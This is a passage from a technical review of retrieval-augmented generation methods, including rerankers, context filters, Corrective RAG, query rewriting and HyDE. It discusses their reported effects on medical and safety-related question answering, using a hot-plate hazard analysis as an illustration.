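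GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024. Current models seem to be less easily distracted, judging by the small losses in *VELD-QA*, and would probably cite fewer irrelevant passages. But replacing the model that writes the answer would not improve a search that covers only a third of the necessary facts, unless the new model also writes the queries or filters the results.

Repeating such an audit for every new model would be expensive, and some researchers use language models as judges instead. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a benchmark related to a RAG system for midwives and doctors in Zanzibar, used a Qwen3.5 model to score the passages. Such judges may score relevance too high, so a team that relied on them could overestimate how well its search works. In an evaluation of *MedTutor* (2026), a teaching system for radiology, three radiologists rated the relevance of retrieved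 papers 2.88 out of 5 on average, while the model judges rated it 4.20.

### Evaluations that favour retrieval

Other medical studies have found retrieval more helpful. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions for cardiologists. All 14 scored higher with retrieval, and nine of the gains were statistically significant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%. DeepSeek R1, which had the highest score without retrieval, gained the least, at 1.2 percentage points.

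The document collection is a likely reason for the difference. Tarabanis and colleagues used 123 cardiology guideline and textbook documents, while Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of texts, including an encyclopedia. The models in the cardiology study also rewrote the search queries, which the paper acknowledges may explain some of the improvement. Its standard system was therefore closer to Kim and colleagues' query-rewriting remedy than to their standard RAG.

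The results for individual models also differ less than the conclusions suggest. GPT-4o gained a statistically insignificant 4.0 points in the cardiology test and lost 0.6 points on the full set of exam cases that Kim and colleagues had sampled from. Llama-3.1-8B gained 32.6 points in cardiology, but it had started at about 25% because it tended to choose answer A whatever the question.

*MED-COPILOT* (2026) reports consistent gains from retrieval with DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5. The system retrieved similar patients' cases as well as medical knowledge, and one of its tasks was to write treatment plans for intensive-care patients. But the main scores for the plans measured how closely they resembled the plans in the original notes, so a plan could score well and still omit a necessary drug.

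Expert ratings of retrieval have been mixed, but two papers report favorable results. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, three medical professionals rated accuracy at 4.76 out of 5 with retrieval and 3.85 without. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) describes earlier expert evaluations as consistently showing fewer invented facts and better accuracy with retrieval.

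Retrieval may make answers less complete. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (Gilson and colleagues, 2024), ten medical students and doctors rated answers to 30 questions about eye diseases without knowing which answers had used retrieval. According to Kim and colleagues, the average completeness rating fell from 3.47 to 3.27 out of 5 with retrieval. The sample is small, and Gilson also worked on the later audit, but the result agrees with the omissions found there.

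*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a study in which blinded physicians preferred the answers of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to those of two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stood by their work. A later preprint, for which OpenEvidence helped to collect the data and paid the physicians, found the opposite. Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their underlying models and in how they present answers.

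### Retrieval as a check on a finished answer

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) audits a system that retrieves passages only after the model has answered, so they cannot influence the first draft. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from its training alone. The system split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the claims about guidelines with passages from four European guidelines. The system then rewrote any claim that the passages appeared to contradict.

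Masimov and colleagues checked all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected in the first round. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. In 235 cases GPT-4.1-mini was wrong, and in the other 87 the claim came from a different source or a different version of the guideline. An evaluation that counted every rejected claim as an error would therefore have roughly doubled the error count.

Masimov and colleagues estimate that the checks still reduced false content by roughly a factor of ten. But the correction step itself introduced 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final answers. The checks were also inconsistent. A single run caught about 36–41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%.

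This order should prevent retrieved passages from displacing what the model already knows, as long as the corrections don't delete anything important. It does little about facts that the first answer left out, since the system checks only the claims in that answer. In the hot-plate example, the system would have no claim about burns to check.

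## Tests of reranking and filtering after retrieval

Rerankers and relevance filters work between the search and the answer, so they can affect what the model writes, whereas checking a finished answer cannot add a hazard that the model left out. But rerankers and filters can only choose among the passages that the retriever found, so they cannot supply a fact that the search missed.

### What a filter gains and loses

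In the medical audit, the average query returned 16 passages, of which 3.5 were relevant and 12.5 were not. A filter that kept 90% of the relevant passages and 20% of the irrelevant ones would leave the model with 3.15 relevant and 2.5 irrelevant passages. Precision would rise from 22% to 56%, but the filter would remove about one relevant passage for every three queries.

Precision is a poor guide to whether such a filter is safe. If the filter kept only 10% of the irrelevant passages, precision would rise further, to 72%. If it instead kept every relevant passage, precision would be 58%. A developer who tunes a filter for precision will therefore tend to make it stricter and lose more relevant passages.

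The trade-off can be roughly estimated with the illustrative values used earlier for the keep-or-drop threshold, where a useless passage lowers the answer score by 0.02 and a useful one raises it by 0.10. Removing ten useless passages then raises the score by 0.20, and losing an average of 0.35 useful ones lowers it by 0.035. If missed hazards count five times as much, the loss rises to 0.175 and almost cancels the gain.

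These averages also obscure the 31% of queries in the audit for which the search found nothing relevant. The filter would still leave about three irrelevant passages for each of them. It would be better to give the model no passages in these cases and let it answer from its training.

### Reranking with a cut-off

A cross-encoder, a common kind of reranker, scores each pair of query and passage for relevance. It is too slow to score millions of passages, so a typical system first retrieves perhaps 50, scores and sorts them, and keeps the top few or those above a minimum score.

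Shim and colleagues tested rerankers on questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored 57.5 out of 100 on average when given the five passages most similar to the query. Reordering the same five passages with a cross-encoder raised the average to 64.4. RankZephyr, which chose five passages from the top 50, raised it only to 59.5. On documents of about 32,000 tokens, the cross-encoder slightly lowered the score, from 71.7 to 70.6.

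The cut-off can also vary with the query. Adaptive-k sorts the similarity scores and cuts the list at the largest gap. With scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.61 and 0.60, it would keep the first three passages. In the same tests on long documents, it did about as well as a fixed five passages for the commercial models (57.8), but much worse for five small open models (41.1, compared with 51.5). On some tasks it kept half of the document or more, probably because the largest gap can occur almost anywhere in a long list of similar scores.

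Neither kind of cut-off removes the most distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a reranker places near the top are more misleading than those it places lower.

### When reranking favours general text

Adding retrieval stages can make this problem worse. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, Muhetaer and colleagues answered patients' questions using a collection of earlier online consultations. One of their systems searched separately by shared words and by embeddings, merged the results, and reranked them with a cross-encoder.

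The merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, usually gives a document 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list that contains it. A document ranked tenth in both lists gets 2/70, or 0.029, which puts it ahead of a document ranked first in one list and missing from the other, which gets 1/61, or 0.016. The method therefore favors documents that match moderately well in both searches, and this may favor general advice.

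One patient asked what could cause intermittent dull abdominal pain. The reference answer distinguished between digestive, urinary and gynaecological causes and included warning signs. The merged and reranked results were mostly about diet, stress and lifestyle. The model's answer included ways to relieve the discomfort, but it did not distinguish between the possible causes or explain when to seek further care.

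Another patient asked whether a stone in the lower part of the kidney was serious. According to the reference answer, stones smaller than 0.4 cm can pass on their own, while those larger than 0.6 cm need shock-wave treatment or endoscopic removal. The search returned a long advertisement for a patented shock-wave machine. The model mixed medical advice with claims from the advertisement and left out the size limits.

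Both cases come from a later test of 250 questions about paediatrics, surgery, men's health and cancer, not from the 350 cancer dialogues used in the first part of the study. Muhetaer and colleagues chose the cases from the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, so they show how the system fails but not how often.

The average results are less clear. The table shows GPT-4o's results when the search used both the title and the full text of the patient's question. ROUGE-L measures how closely the sequence of words in an answer matches that in the doctor's answer.

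| Retrieval method | ROUGE-L | Human rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.149 | 4.66 |
| Embedding search, then reranking | 0.155 | 4.73 |
| Two merged searches | 0.157 | 4.71 |
| Two merged searches, then reranking | 0.140 | 4.71 |

Merging and then reranking gave the lowest ROUGE-L score, but the human ratings did not fall. This may be because the raters scored readability, accuracy and authenticity, and a generic answer that omits the important causes can do well on all three. The paper describes the raters both as "simulated physician raters" and as three experienced specialists, so it is unclear who they were.

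Muhetaer and colleagues conclude that how they indexed the documents mattered more than the retrieval algorithm. On the cancer dialogues, they compared an index of the doctors' answers with an index of the short titles of the patients' questions. Titles contain fewer incidental details, so they should be easier to match with a new question. With GPT-3.5, the title index raised the ROUGE-L score from 0.140 to 0.148.

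This gain is only slightly larger than that from merging two searches (0.0086 versus 0.0076). It could be due to chance (p = 0.083), although the improvements on several other measures were statistically significant. The two comparisons also used different models and questions. Indexing by title takes little work and seems worth trying, but these results don't show that it matters more than the algorithm.

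A team worried about general text could also reserve some places in the prompt for particular safety documents so that a reranker could not drop them.

### Keeping only the useful sentences

Even a relevant passage may contain only one useful sentence. In *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) trained a model, FILCO, to select sentences instead of whole passages. They first needed examples of useful sentences, and they tried three ways of identifying them:

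- String inclusion: the sentence contains the correct answer word for word.
- Word overlap: the sentence shares enough words with the correct answer or, for fact-checking tasks, with the claim.
- Conditional cross-mutual information: the sentence makes the model more likely to produce the correct answer.

The third measure is a ratio. For a query q, a correct answer o and a sentence t,

CXMI(t) = P(o | t, q) / P(o | q)

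If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 without the sentence and 0.5 with it, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio below 1 means the sentence makes the correct answer less likely.

One fact-checking example shows why the choice of measure matters. The claim was that people began to domesticate the horse around 2000 BC. Word overlap selected a sentence about chariot burials from about 2000 BC, which seems to support the claim. The third measure selected a sentence that dates domestication to about 3500 BC, which refutes it.

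All three measures can require the correct answer, which a system in use does not have. Wang and colleagues therefore used the selected sentences to train a filter that takes only the query and the passages as input. They tested it on six tasks with two models, FLAN-T5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), which they also trained to answer from filtered text. When each question came with one passage, scores rose by an average of 2.8 points for FLAN-T5 and 3.0 for Llama 2, and inputs became 44–64% shorter.

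The benefit of filtering depended heavily on the task. With five passages, it raised FLAN-T5's accuracy on questions that people had typed into Google from 47.6% to 61.8%, but its score on questions that need a long explanation rose only from 72.7 to 73.9. Writing a hazard list is more like the second task. The training examples also contained at most one selected sentence each, which suits a question with one answer but not an analysis that needs several.

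RECOMP, another method from 2023, has two versions. As Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Provence*, one version compares the embedding of each sentence with that of the query and keeps a fixed number of the closest sentences. The other version writes a short summary of the relevant information, or nothing if there is none. The summary can contain invented facts.

Provence, a method proposed by Chirkova and colleagues, reads the query and the whole passage together and estimates whether to keep each token. It keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold, so it can retain any number of sentences, including none. The same model produces a reranking score, so pruning adds almost no computation for a system that already uses a reranker. On 50 questions with five documents each, a standalone version of Provence took 25 seconds, while generating RECOMP's summaries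 took 499 seconds.

*XProvence* (2026), a multilingual successor, notes that reading the whole passage also lets the model use references between sentences when it decides what to remove. A filter that judges each sentence separately might keep "This model is unsuitable for flammable solvents" but delete the sentence that names the hot plate, leaving it unclear what "this model" refers to.

The main benefit of Provence is that it reduces computation. Chirkova and colleagues report "negligible to no drop in performance", not better answers. Provence's training labels could also be a problem when the task is to list hazards. Llama-3-8B answered each training question from a passage and cited the sentences it used, which were then labelled as sentences to keep. If Llama had left out burns when answering a question about hazards, the sentence about burns would have been labelled irrelevant.

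### Checking whether a passage supports the answer

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that runs after the model has written an answer. The model answers each question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without. A small second model then judges whether the passage entails the first answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the passage is. If it does, the system uses that answer; otherwise, it uses the answer written without the passage.

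The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions. Yoran and colleagues gave the model either the top Google result or a random passage. For questions that combine several facts, the model searched at each step.

| Type of question | No retrieval | Top result | Top result with filter | Random passage | Random passage with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts (Natural Questions) | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
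| Linked facts (2WikiMQA) | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Linked facts (Bamboogle) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| Implicit reasoning (StrategyQA) | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Estimates (Fermi) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

The filter removed almost all the harm from random passages, but it also removed much of the benefit of good ones. On 2WikiMQA, retrieval raised the score by 21.1 points without the filter but only 7.0 with it.

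Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the filter gave a low entailment score even though retrieval had led to the correct answer. In about half of them, the passage did entail the answer and the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was correct but the passage did not fully support it, partly because the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. Good hazard analysis often combines a source with background knowledge in this way. A manual may give a hot plate's maximum temperature without mentioning that ethanol vapour can ignite, and a strict entailment check would reject the conclusion that the hot plate could ignite the vapour.

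Their other approach was to train the model itself to cope with bad passages. They paired about 1,000 questions at random with the top search result, a low-ranked result or an unrelated passage. On Natural Questions, the trained Llama-2-13B scored 45.7 with the top result and 33.8 with a random passage. A version trained only with top results scored 46.3 and 31.4. Including bad passages in training therefore lowered the score by only 0.6 points with the top result and raised it by 2.4 points with a random passage. A version trained and tested without retrieval scored 34.1, so random passages did almost no harm to the model with mixed training.

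Llama 2 is long obsolete, but developers may now use the same approach by including messy search results in ordinary training. This would help explain why recent models are less easily distracted.

### Grading the search and choosing an action

The methods so far remove text but do not look for anything better. Corrective RAG, which Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, adds that step. A small model grades each retrieved document on a scale from −1 to 1, and the system then chooses one of three actions:

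- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system treats the search as correct. It splits the documents into strips of a few sentences, grades each strip and keeps the relevant ones.
- If every document scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches the web.
- In all other cases, it treats the search as ambiguous and combines the filtered documents with web results.

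With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), this raised accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9% on questions about lesser-known subjects and from 48.9% to 59.5% on true-or-false health claims. Filtering the strips seems to have mattered more than choosing between three actions. On the questions about lesser-known subjects, accuracy fell to 49.8% when Yan and colleagues removed the filtering, but stayed at or above 53.2% when they removed any one of the actions.

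Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, repeated the test with a different small model, Phi-3-mini. Without web search, Corrective RAG raised accuracy on lesser-known subjects from 51.4% to 54.4%, a slightly smaller gain. With Wikipedia search in place of Google, accuracy was 53.2%. On science questions, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.2%, a gain of about five questions out of 1,172.

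Yalavarthi also looked at which words influenced the grader in nine examples. The grader seemed to rely mostly on matching names. It gave a good score to a document about Henry Feilden for a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, but a low score to a correct document for "Who directed Titanic?" It graded the search as ambiguous for 88.3% of the science questions, which rarely name a person. Nine examples are few, but it is reasonable to worry that a grader that matches names might accept any passage that mentions toluene, including the one about sealed flasks.

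The web search is also less useful for specialised safety work. A manufacturer's internal brake specification is not online, so if the system cannot find it in the company's own documents, it should report to the engineer that the specification is missing.

Asai and colleagues introduced Self-RAG in 2023. They trained Llama 2 to output special markers that indicate whether it needs to search and how good the retrieved passages and its own statements are. Yan and colleagues report that this model scored 72.4% on the health claims with Self-RAG and 39.0% with ordinary RAG. When they applied the Self-RAG procedure to a Llama 2 model without this training, it scored 0.7%. Guessing true or false would give about 50%, so that model was presumably not producing valid answers.

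Current models can search and assess the results in response to ordinary instructions, so developers no longer need special markers for this. However, the models don't necessarily assess the results well. In the medical audit's trial of remedies, GPT-4o discarded two-thirds of the relevant passages when used as a filter without further training.

### Learning how many passages to keep

A fixed number of passages will be too many for some queries and too few for others. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki trained a classifier to predict from the question whether its answer combines two, three or four facts, and retrieved that many passages instead of the usual five.

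The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on three sets of questions. Every test used the same reranker, and a small model called Flan-T5-XL wrote the answers.

| Method | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five passages | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Predicted number of passages | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| Five passages, from which a language model selects the predicted number | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |
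| The same, with the most relevant passages last | 20.2 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

Retrieving only the predicted number of passages lowered the score on two of the three datasets. With a simple embedding search on MuSiQue, even the correct number of passages gave 12.8%, compared with 14.1% for a fixed five, so the classifier's mistakes were not the main reason. If an answer needs two facts and the second relevant passage ranks fourth in the results, retrieving two passages will miss it.

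It worked better to retrieve five passages and then have another language model, Mistral Nemo, select the predicted number of them. When Mistral Nemo also chose how many to keep, the score on MuSiQue was 17.1%, slightly worse than with no selection.

The gains partly reflect how easily Flan-T5-XL is distracted. On questions that combine two facts, adding one distracting passage to the relevant ones lowered its performance by more than 26%. The classifier would also be hard to adapt to safety analysis, because a laboratory scenario does not show how many hazards it contains in the way that a question's wording can show that it combines three facts.

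Shim and colleagues developed LDAR (Learning Distraction-Aware Retrieval), which selects passages using only the list of their similarity scores, without using their text. It learns by trial and error which part of the list leads to correct answers.

For each query, the program sorts all the passages from least to most similar. A small neural network then picks a lower and an upper limit, and the language model receives every passage between them. With 100 passages and limits of 0.60 and 0.95, for example, the model would get the 60th to the 95th. The program would leave out the five most similar passages, which no top-k rule can do. This could be useful if the closest matches are also the most distracting.

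During training, the language model answers the question from the selected passages, and the selector gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training step is

θ_new = θ + γ × r × ∇ log π(selection)

Here θ is the selector's parameters, r is the reward, γ is the step size, and π(selection) is the probability of the selection it made. A correct answer therefore makes similar selections more likely. Shim and colleagues also tried making a separate yes-or-no choice for each passage, but this drifted towards keeping the whole document, probably because there were too many combinations to explore.

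The table shows average scores for the four commercial models on documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Text in the prompt | Finding facts | Reasoning | Comparing | Declining when the answer is missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar passages | 61.7 | 62.6 | 34.1 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| The same five, reranked | 75.2 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
| Whole document | 88.0 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 70.0 |
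| LDAR's selection | 90.5 | 82.7 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 76.2 |

LDAR did best on the first three tasks while using about half of the document's text. For the small open models, it kept about a quarter of the text and raised their average to 61.6, compared with 43.7 with the whole document. This fits the evidence that weaker models are more easily distracted.

The commercial models did far worse with five passages than with the whole document, because missing text harmed them more than irrelevant text did. The gap was largest in finding facts, at 26 points.

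However, LDAR was worse than reranked RAG at declining to answer when the document did not contain the answer. Shim and colleagues could not fix this by training it on such questions, because it learned to select irrelevant passages, or none, so that the language model would refuse. A safety team could run into a similar problem if the reward counted only false hazards, because the selector might learn to withhold passages so that the model would write a shorter list.

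LDAR also needs training questions with known answers, and a team that changed models would probably have to retrain it. When Shim and colleagues applied trained selectors to two new sets of questions, LDAR's advantage was smaller. The commercial models scored 81.8 with LDAR and 78.0 with the full text on one set, and 61.0 with LDAR and 59.0 with the full text on the other. Shim and colleagues also searched within a limited text for each question, which is closer to searching one long manual than a collection of millions of articles.

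### Passages that are useful only together

Most filters judge each passage separately, so they can remove two passages that are useful only together. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Shapley value, a way of dividing the result of a joint effort among its contributors. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the answer score when it is added to the prompt, taken over every possible order of adding the passages one at a time.

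In the earlier hot-plate example, the warning about the external controller and the passage identifying "this model" each lowered the score by 0.02 alone, but together they raised it by 0.10. Adding either passage first lowers the score by 0.02, and adding the other then raises it by 0.12. Each passage's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, (−0.02 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.05, so a filter that keeps passages with positive values would keep both.

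The Shapley value also gives sensible results for duplicates. Suppose two passages contain the same warning, and either one alone raises the score by 0.10. A filter that measures how the score changes when one passage is removed would find no change for either, and might then delete both. Each passage has a Shapley value of 0.05, so a filter based on Shapley values would keep both.

Ten sentences can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so Chen and colleagues sample 50 orders at random. They use a small neural network to estimate the value of each set of sentences instead of running the language model every time. They also prove an upper limit on the sampling error, but for ten sentences and 50 orders, that limit is about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence. The real error is probably much smaller, but the limit is too high to be useful. They recommend using more samples.

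On three of their datasets, Chen and colleagues' method ranked supporting sentences above distracting ones better than the alternatives they tested. The word-based search BM25 was better at finding a single fact in a long text. Chen and colleagues describe their experiments as feasibility studies. They also trained the network on sentences that people had labelled as supporting an answer, and a hazard analysis rarely comes with such labels.

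### Filters for current models

The 2026 survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* still includes FILCO, RECOMP and Provence among the methods for refining retrieved text. It also covers newer methods that do more than delete sentences, such as SLIDERS, which organises long documents into database tables. A safety team might use a table with one row for each product version and its temperature limit, which would make it harder to confuse two versions.

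Removing old text can also help recent models working as agents. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.0% of the work in a set of 50 hotel tasks when it kept its full history, and 92.0% when it kept only its last five tool calls. Adding summaries raised the figure to 94.5%. This is only indirect evidence for filtering in RAG, because the text removed was the agent's own history rather than retrieved passages.

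Filtering can help the strongest models less, because extra pages do them less harm. In *VELD-QA*, extra pages lowered the scores of Claude models and GPT-6 Astra by 1.9 to 4.2 points, while a missing page lowered them by 35 to 39. Even a filter that removed every extra page would therefore do more harm than good if it lost a necessary page in more than roughly 5% to 12% of queries. The filter in the arithmetic example loses 10% of relevant passages, so at best it would do about as much good as harm. The same filter could be well worth using with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score fell far more when extra pages were added.

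## Tests of query rewriting and document preparation before retrieval

A developer can try to improve the search by changing the query or preparing the documents differently, instead of filtering the results. Another option is to skip retrieval where it is unlikely to help.

Researchers have rarely tested query rewriting or document preparation on safety tasks. The closest cases are a comparison on the US National Electrical Code and the medical trial in which Kim and colleagues searched with a model's first answer. The other results below come from general knowledge questions, finance, fact-checking, company documents and scientific papers.

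### Rewriting the query

The simplest change is to have a language model rephrase the query before the search. It might turn the hot-plate question into "fire, burn and inhalation hazards of heating flammable solvents in open vessels", which would match guidance that never mentions ethanol or toluene. But the new wording would also match more general guidance, and it drops the term "hot plate", which the manufacturer's manual presumably uses.

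In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) tested this kind of rewriting with a small model, Ministral 8B, and four versions of two embedding models. Kotte measured retrieval with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on average for finance questions, raised it by 5.1% for questions about COVID-19, and made almost no difference for scientific claims. The COVID-19 set has only 50 queries, so that gain is uncertain.

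Nearly all the rewrites replaced some words, and the effect depended on whether the new words were closer to those in the documents. One finance question asked about transferring stock into a retirement account. The rewrite changed "transfer" to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and the query's score fell from 1.0 to 0. In the COVID-19 set, changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" raised a query's score from 0.32 to 0.87. Safety standards use fixed terms such as "controllability", so they are probably more like the finance documents. With a stricter prompt that told the model to keep all technical terms, the share of finance queries that got worse fell from 35.3% to 23.6%.

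Adding rewritten queries to the original seems safer than replacing it. Shanian, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Better Together*, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite queries for a search that already included a reranker. On 470 questions about a simulated company's 512,000 documents, the original query put at least one relevant document in the top ten 39.2% of the time. The best single method, rewording with synonyms, raised this to 42.9%, and merging the results of five methods, including the original query, raised it to 53.0%. Searching more deeply with the original query alone reached only about 44.3%, so most of the gain came from the variety of queries.

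Merging did not always help. On a set of ambiguous questions, the five methods together scored 93.0%, compared with 95.5% for the best single method. The measure is also too lenient for hazard lists, because it counts a search as successful after one relevant document, whereas hazard analysis depends on finding a larger share of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, searching with related questions raised the success rate from 97.1% to 97.7% but lowered the share of relevant documents found from 87.7% to 86.3%.

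### Splitting a compound question

A model can also split a long query into several short ones. The hot-plate query might become "Can a hot plate ignite ethanol or toluene vapour?", "What does breathing toluene vapour do?" and "What injuries do hot plates cause?" The last query could well retrieve a passage about burns that the original search missed.

Splitting should also reduce the number of general passages retrieved. In the earlier example with invented embeddings, a specific passage and a general one were equally similar (0.5) to a query about four subjects. If the query were only about the specific passage's subject, the specific passage would have a similarity of 1.0 and the general one 0.25.

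But short queries lose the connection between the parts of a question. A search about hot-plate injuries may return text on faulty wiring, and a search about toluene may return the passage on sealed flasks. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore searches with each short question, pools the results and reranks them. *Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reranks results against the original question, which should lower the rank of the sealed-flask passage. It also matches the short questions with an index of questions that each passage can answer, similar to indexing patients' consultations by title.

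The benefit may be small if the search is already good. *R²Adapter* (2026) breaks queries into relations between named things and searches a graph of linked facts. With this method, the share of relevant passages found rose by less than 1.5% in most settings.

### Searching with a draft answer

Hypothetical document embeddings (HyDE) use a made-up answer as the search query. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced the method. A language model first writes a passage that answers the question, and the embedding model then converts this draft into an embedding. The draft may contain false details, but it resembles a real answer more closely than a question does. With N drafts d₁ to d_N, a query q and an embedding model f, the search uses the average

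v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

On one set of web searches, HyDE raised nDCG@10 from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100 for a retriever trained without examples of relevant documents. A version trained with such examples scored 62.1 without HyDE, 67.4 with HyDE when a large GPT-3 model wrote the drafts, and 60.2 when a much smaller model wrote them. Current retrievers have usually been trained with such examples, so HyDE has less room to improve their results. On the company documents in the test by Shanian and colleagues, HyDE alone raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 39.5%.

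For safety analysis, the main risk is that the draft steers the search towards hazards the model would have named without retrieval. GPT-4o's answer to the original hot-plate scenario covered only fire risks. Suppose an embedding had just three numbers, for fire, burns and vapour exposure, and the query gave each equal weight. A passage about any one of these would have a similarity of 0.58 to the query. If HyDE averaged the query with a draft about fire alone, the similarity would rise to 0.89 for the fire passage and fall to 0.33 for the other two. With a small top-k, the search could then return five passages about fire, and the literature would appear to support the model's original omission of the other hazards.

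The best evidence for this risk comes from fact-checking. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, checked whether GPT-4o-mini's drafts already contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. The table shows the percentage of evidence found in the top five results.

| Search | Wikipedia claims | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|
| Without HyDE, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 |
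| With HyDE, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| With HyDE, draft contained evidence | 40.0 | 68.4 |
| With HyDE, draft contained no evidence | 23.4 | 50.8 |

When the model did not already have the evidence, HyDE did worse than the average for searches without HyDE. The comparison is imperfect because the first row covers all claims, and those in the last row may be harder. Still, HyDE seems to work best for finding a source for something the model already knows, and a hazard search also has to find what the model doesn't know. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in the title of their paper, *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*.

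*Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) has a language model judge the relevance of real documents instead of relying on an invented one. Another alternative lets the model decide when a draft would help. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), an agent that made this choice beat a system that used HyDE on every query by 2 and 1.5 points on two tasks. Neither approach would fully remove the steering risk, so a cautious team could reserve some places in the prompt for results from the original query to keep a one-sided draft from filling them all.

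### Keeping a list of open questions

A single search is often not enough, because the next query depends on what the last one found. An agent can search repeatedly, but it may lose track of what it still needs. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, give the example of a question about who married the publisher of the newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may settle on one of the newspaper's writers instead and spend its remaining searches on his marriage.

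Their system, ExecutionRAG, gives the agent a register of sub-questions. It runs one search, writes the register from the question and the first results, and then searches for one open item at a time. The agent marks an item as resolved when it judges the evidence sufficient. A program prevents open items from being dropped without an explicit decision and records every supporting passage. The agent answers once no items are open, or gives a partial answer if it runs out of searches.

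Wei and colleagues tested the register on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini, keeping the retriever and documents the same. The number of wrong answers classed as missing a necessary passage fell from 382 to 234, and from 383 to 274 with another embedding model. The retriever could therefore have found many of the missing passages if the agent had searched for them.

The answers improved much less than the search did. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, rose from 44.9% to 50.2%. The failure analysis implies a smaller gain, to 46.7%, because it counts 551 wrong answers without the register and 533 with it. Reasoning errors, which include answering before the evidence was sufficient, rose from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers, and abstentions rose from 7% to 13%.

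Part of this shift comes from how Wei and colleagues labelled the errors. If ExecutionRAG marked an item as resolved too early, they counted a reasoning error even if a passage was missing. The ordinary agent has no register, so they usually counted the same mistake as missing evidence. This labelling exaggerates both the rise in premature answers and the fall in missing-evidence errors from 382 to 234. The register nearly doubled the cost per question, from $0.0034 to $0.0064.

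For the hot-plate query, a register could list vapour exposure as unresolved until the agent found a passage about it. But if the agent never added burns to the register, it could resolve every item and stop with an incomplete list of hazards. A safety team could fill the register in advance with standard hazard categories or HAZOP guidewords, so the agent would have to consider each one. Wei and colleagues did not test this, and the model would still decide when an item was resolved.

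### Adding labels and notes to passages

Document preparation can make each passage understandable on its own. The ambiguous warning about the hot plate's external controller would be much more useful with a label naming the model and the edition of the manual. A label for the operating phase could separate advice on heating from advice on cleaning or storage.

Anthropic introduced a general version of this idea, Contextual Retrieval, in 2024. A language model reads the whole document and writes a short note on where each passage fits. The program adds the note to the passage before creating the embedding and the word index. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), in Anthropic's own tests, using the notes in the embeddings alone reduced failures to find the right passage in the top 20 by 35%. Adding a word-based search with the same notes increased the reduction to 49%, and adding a reranker as well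 increased it to 67%.
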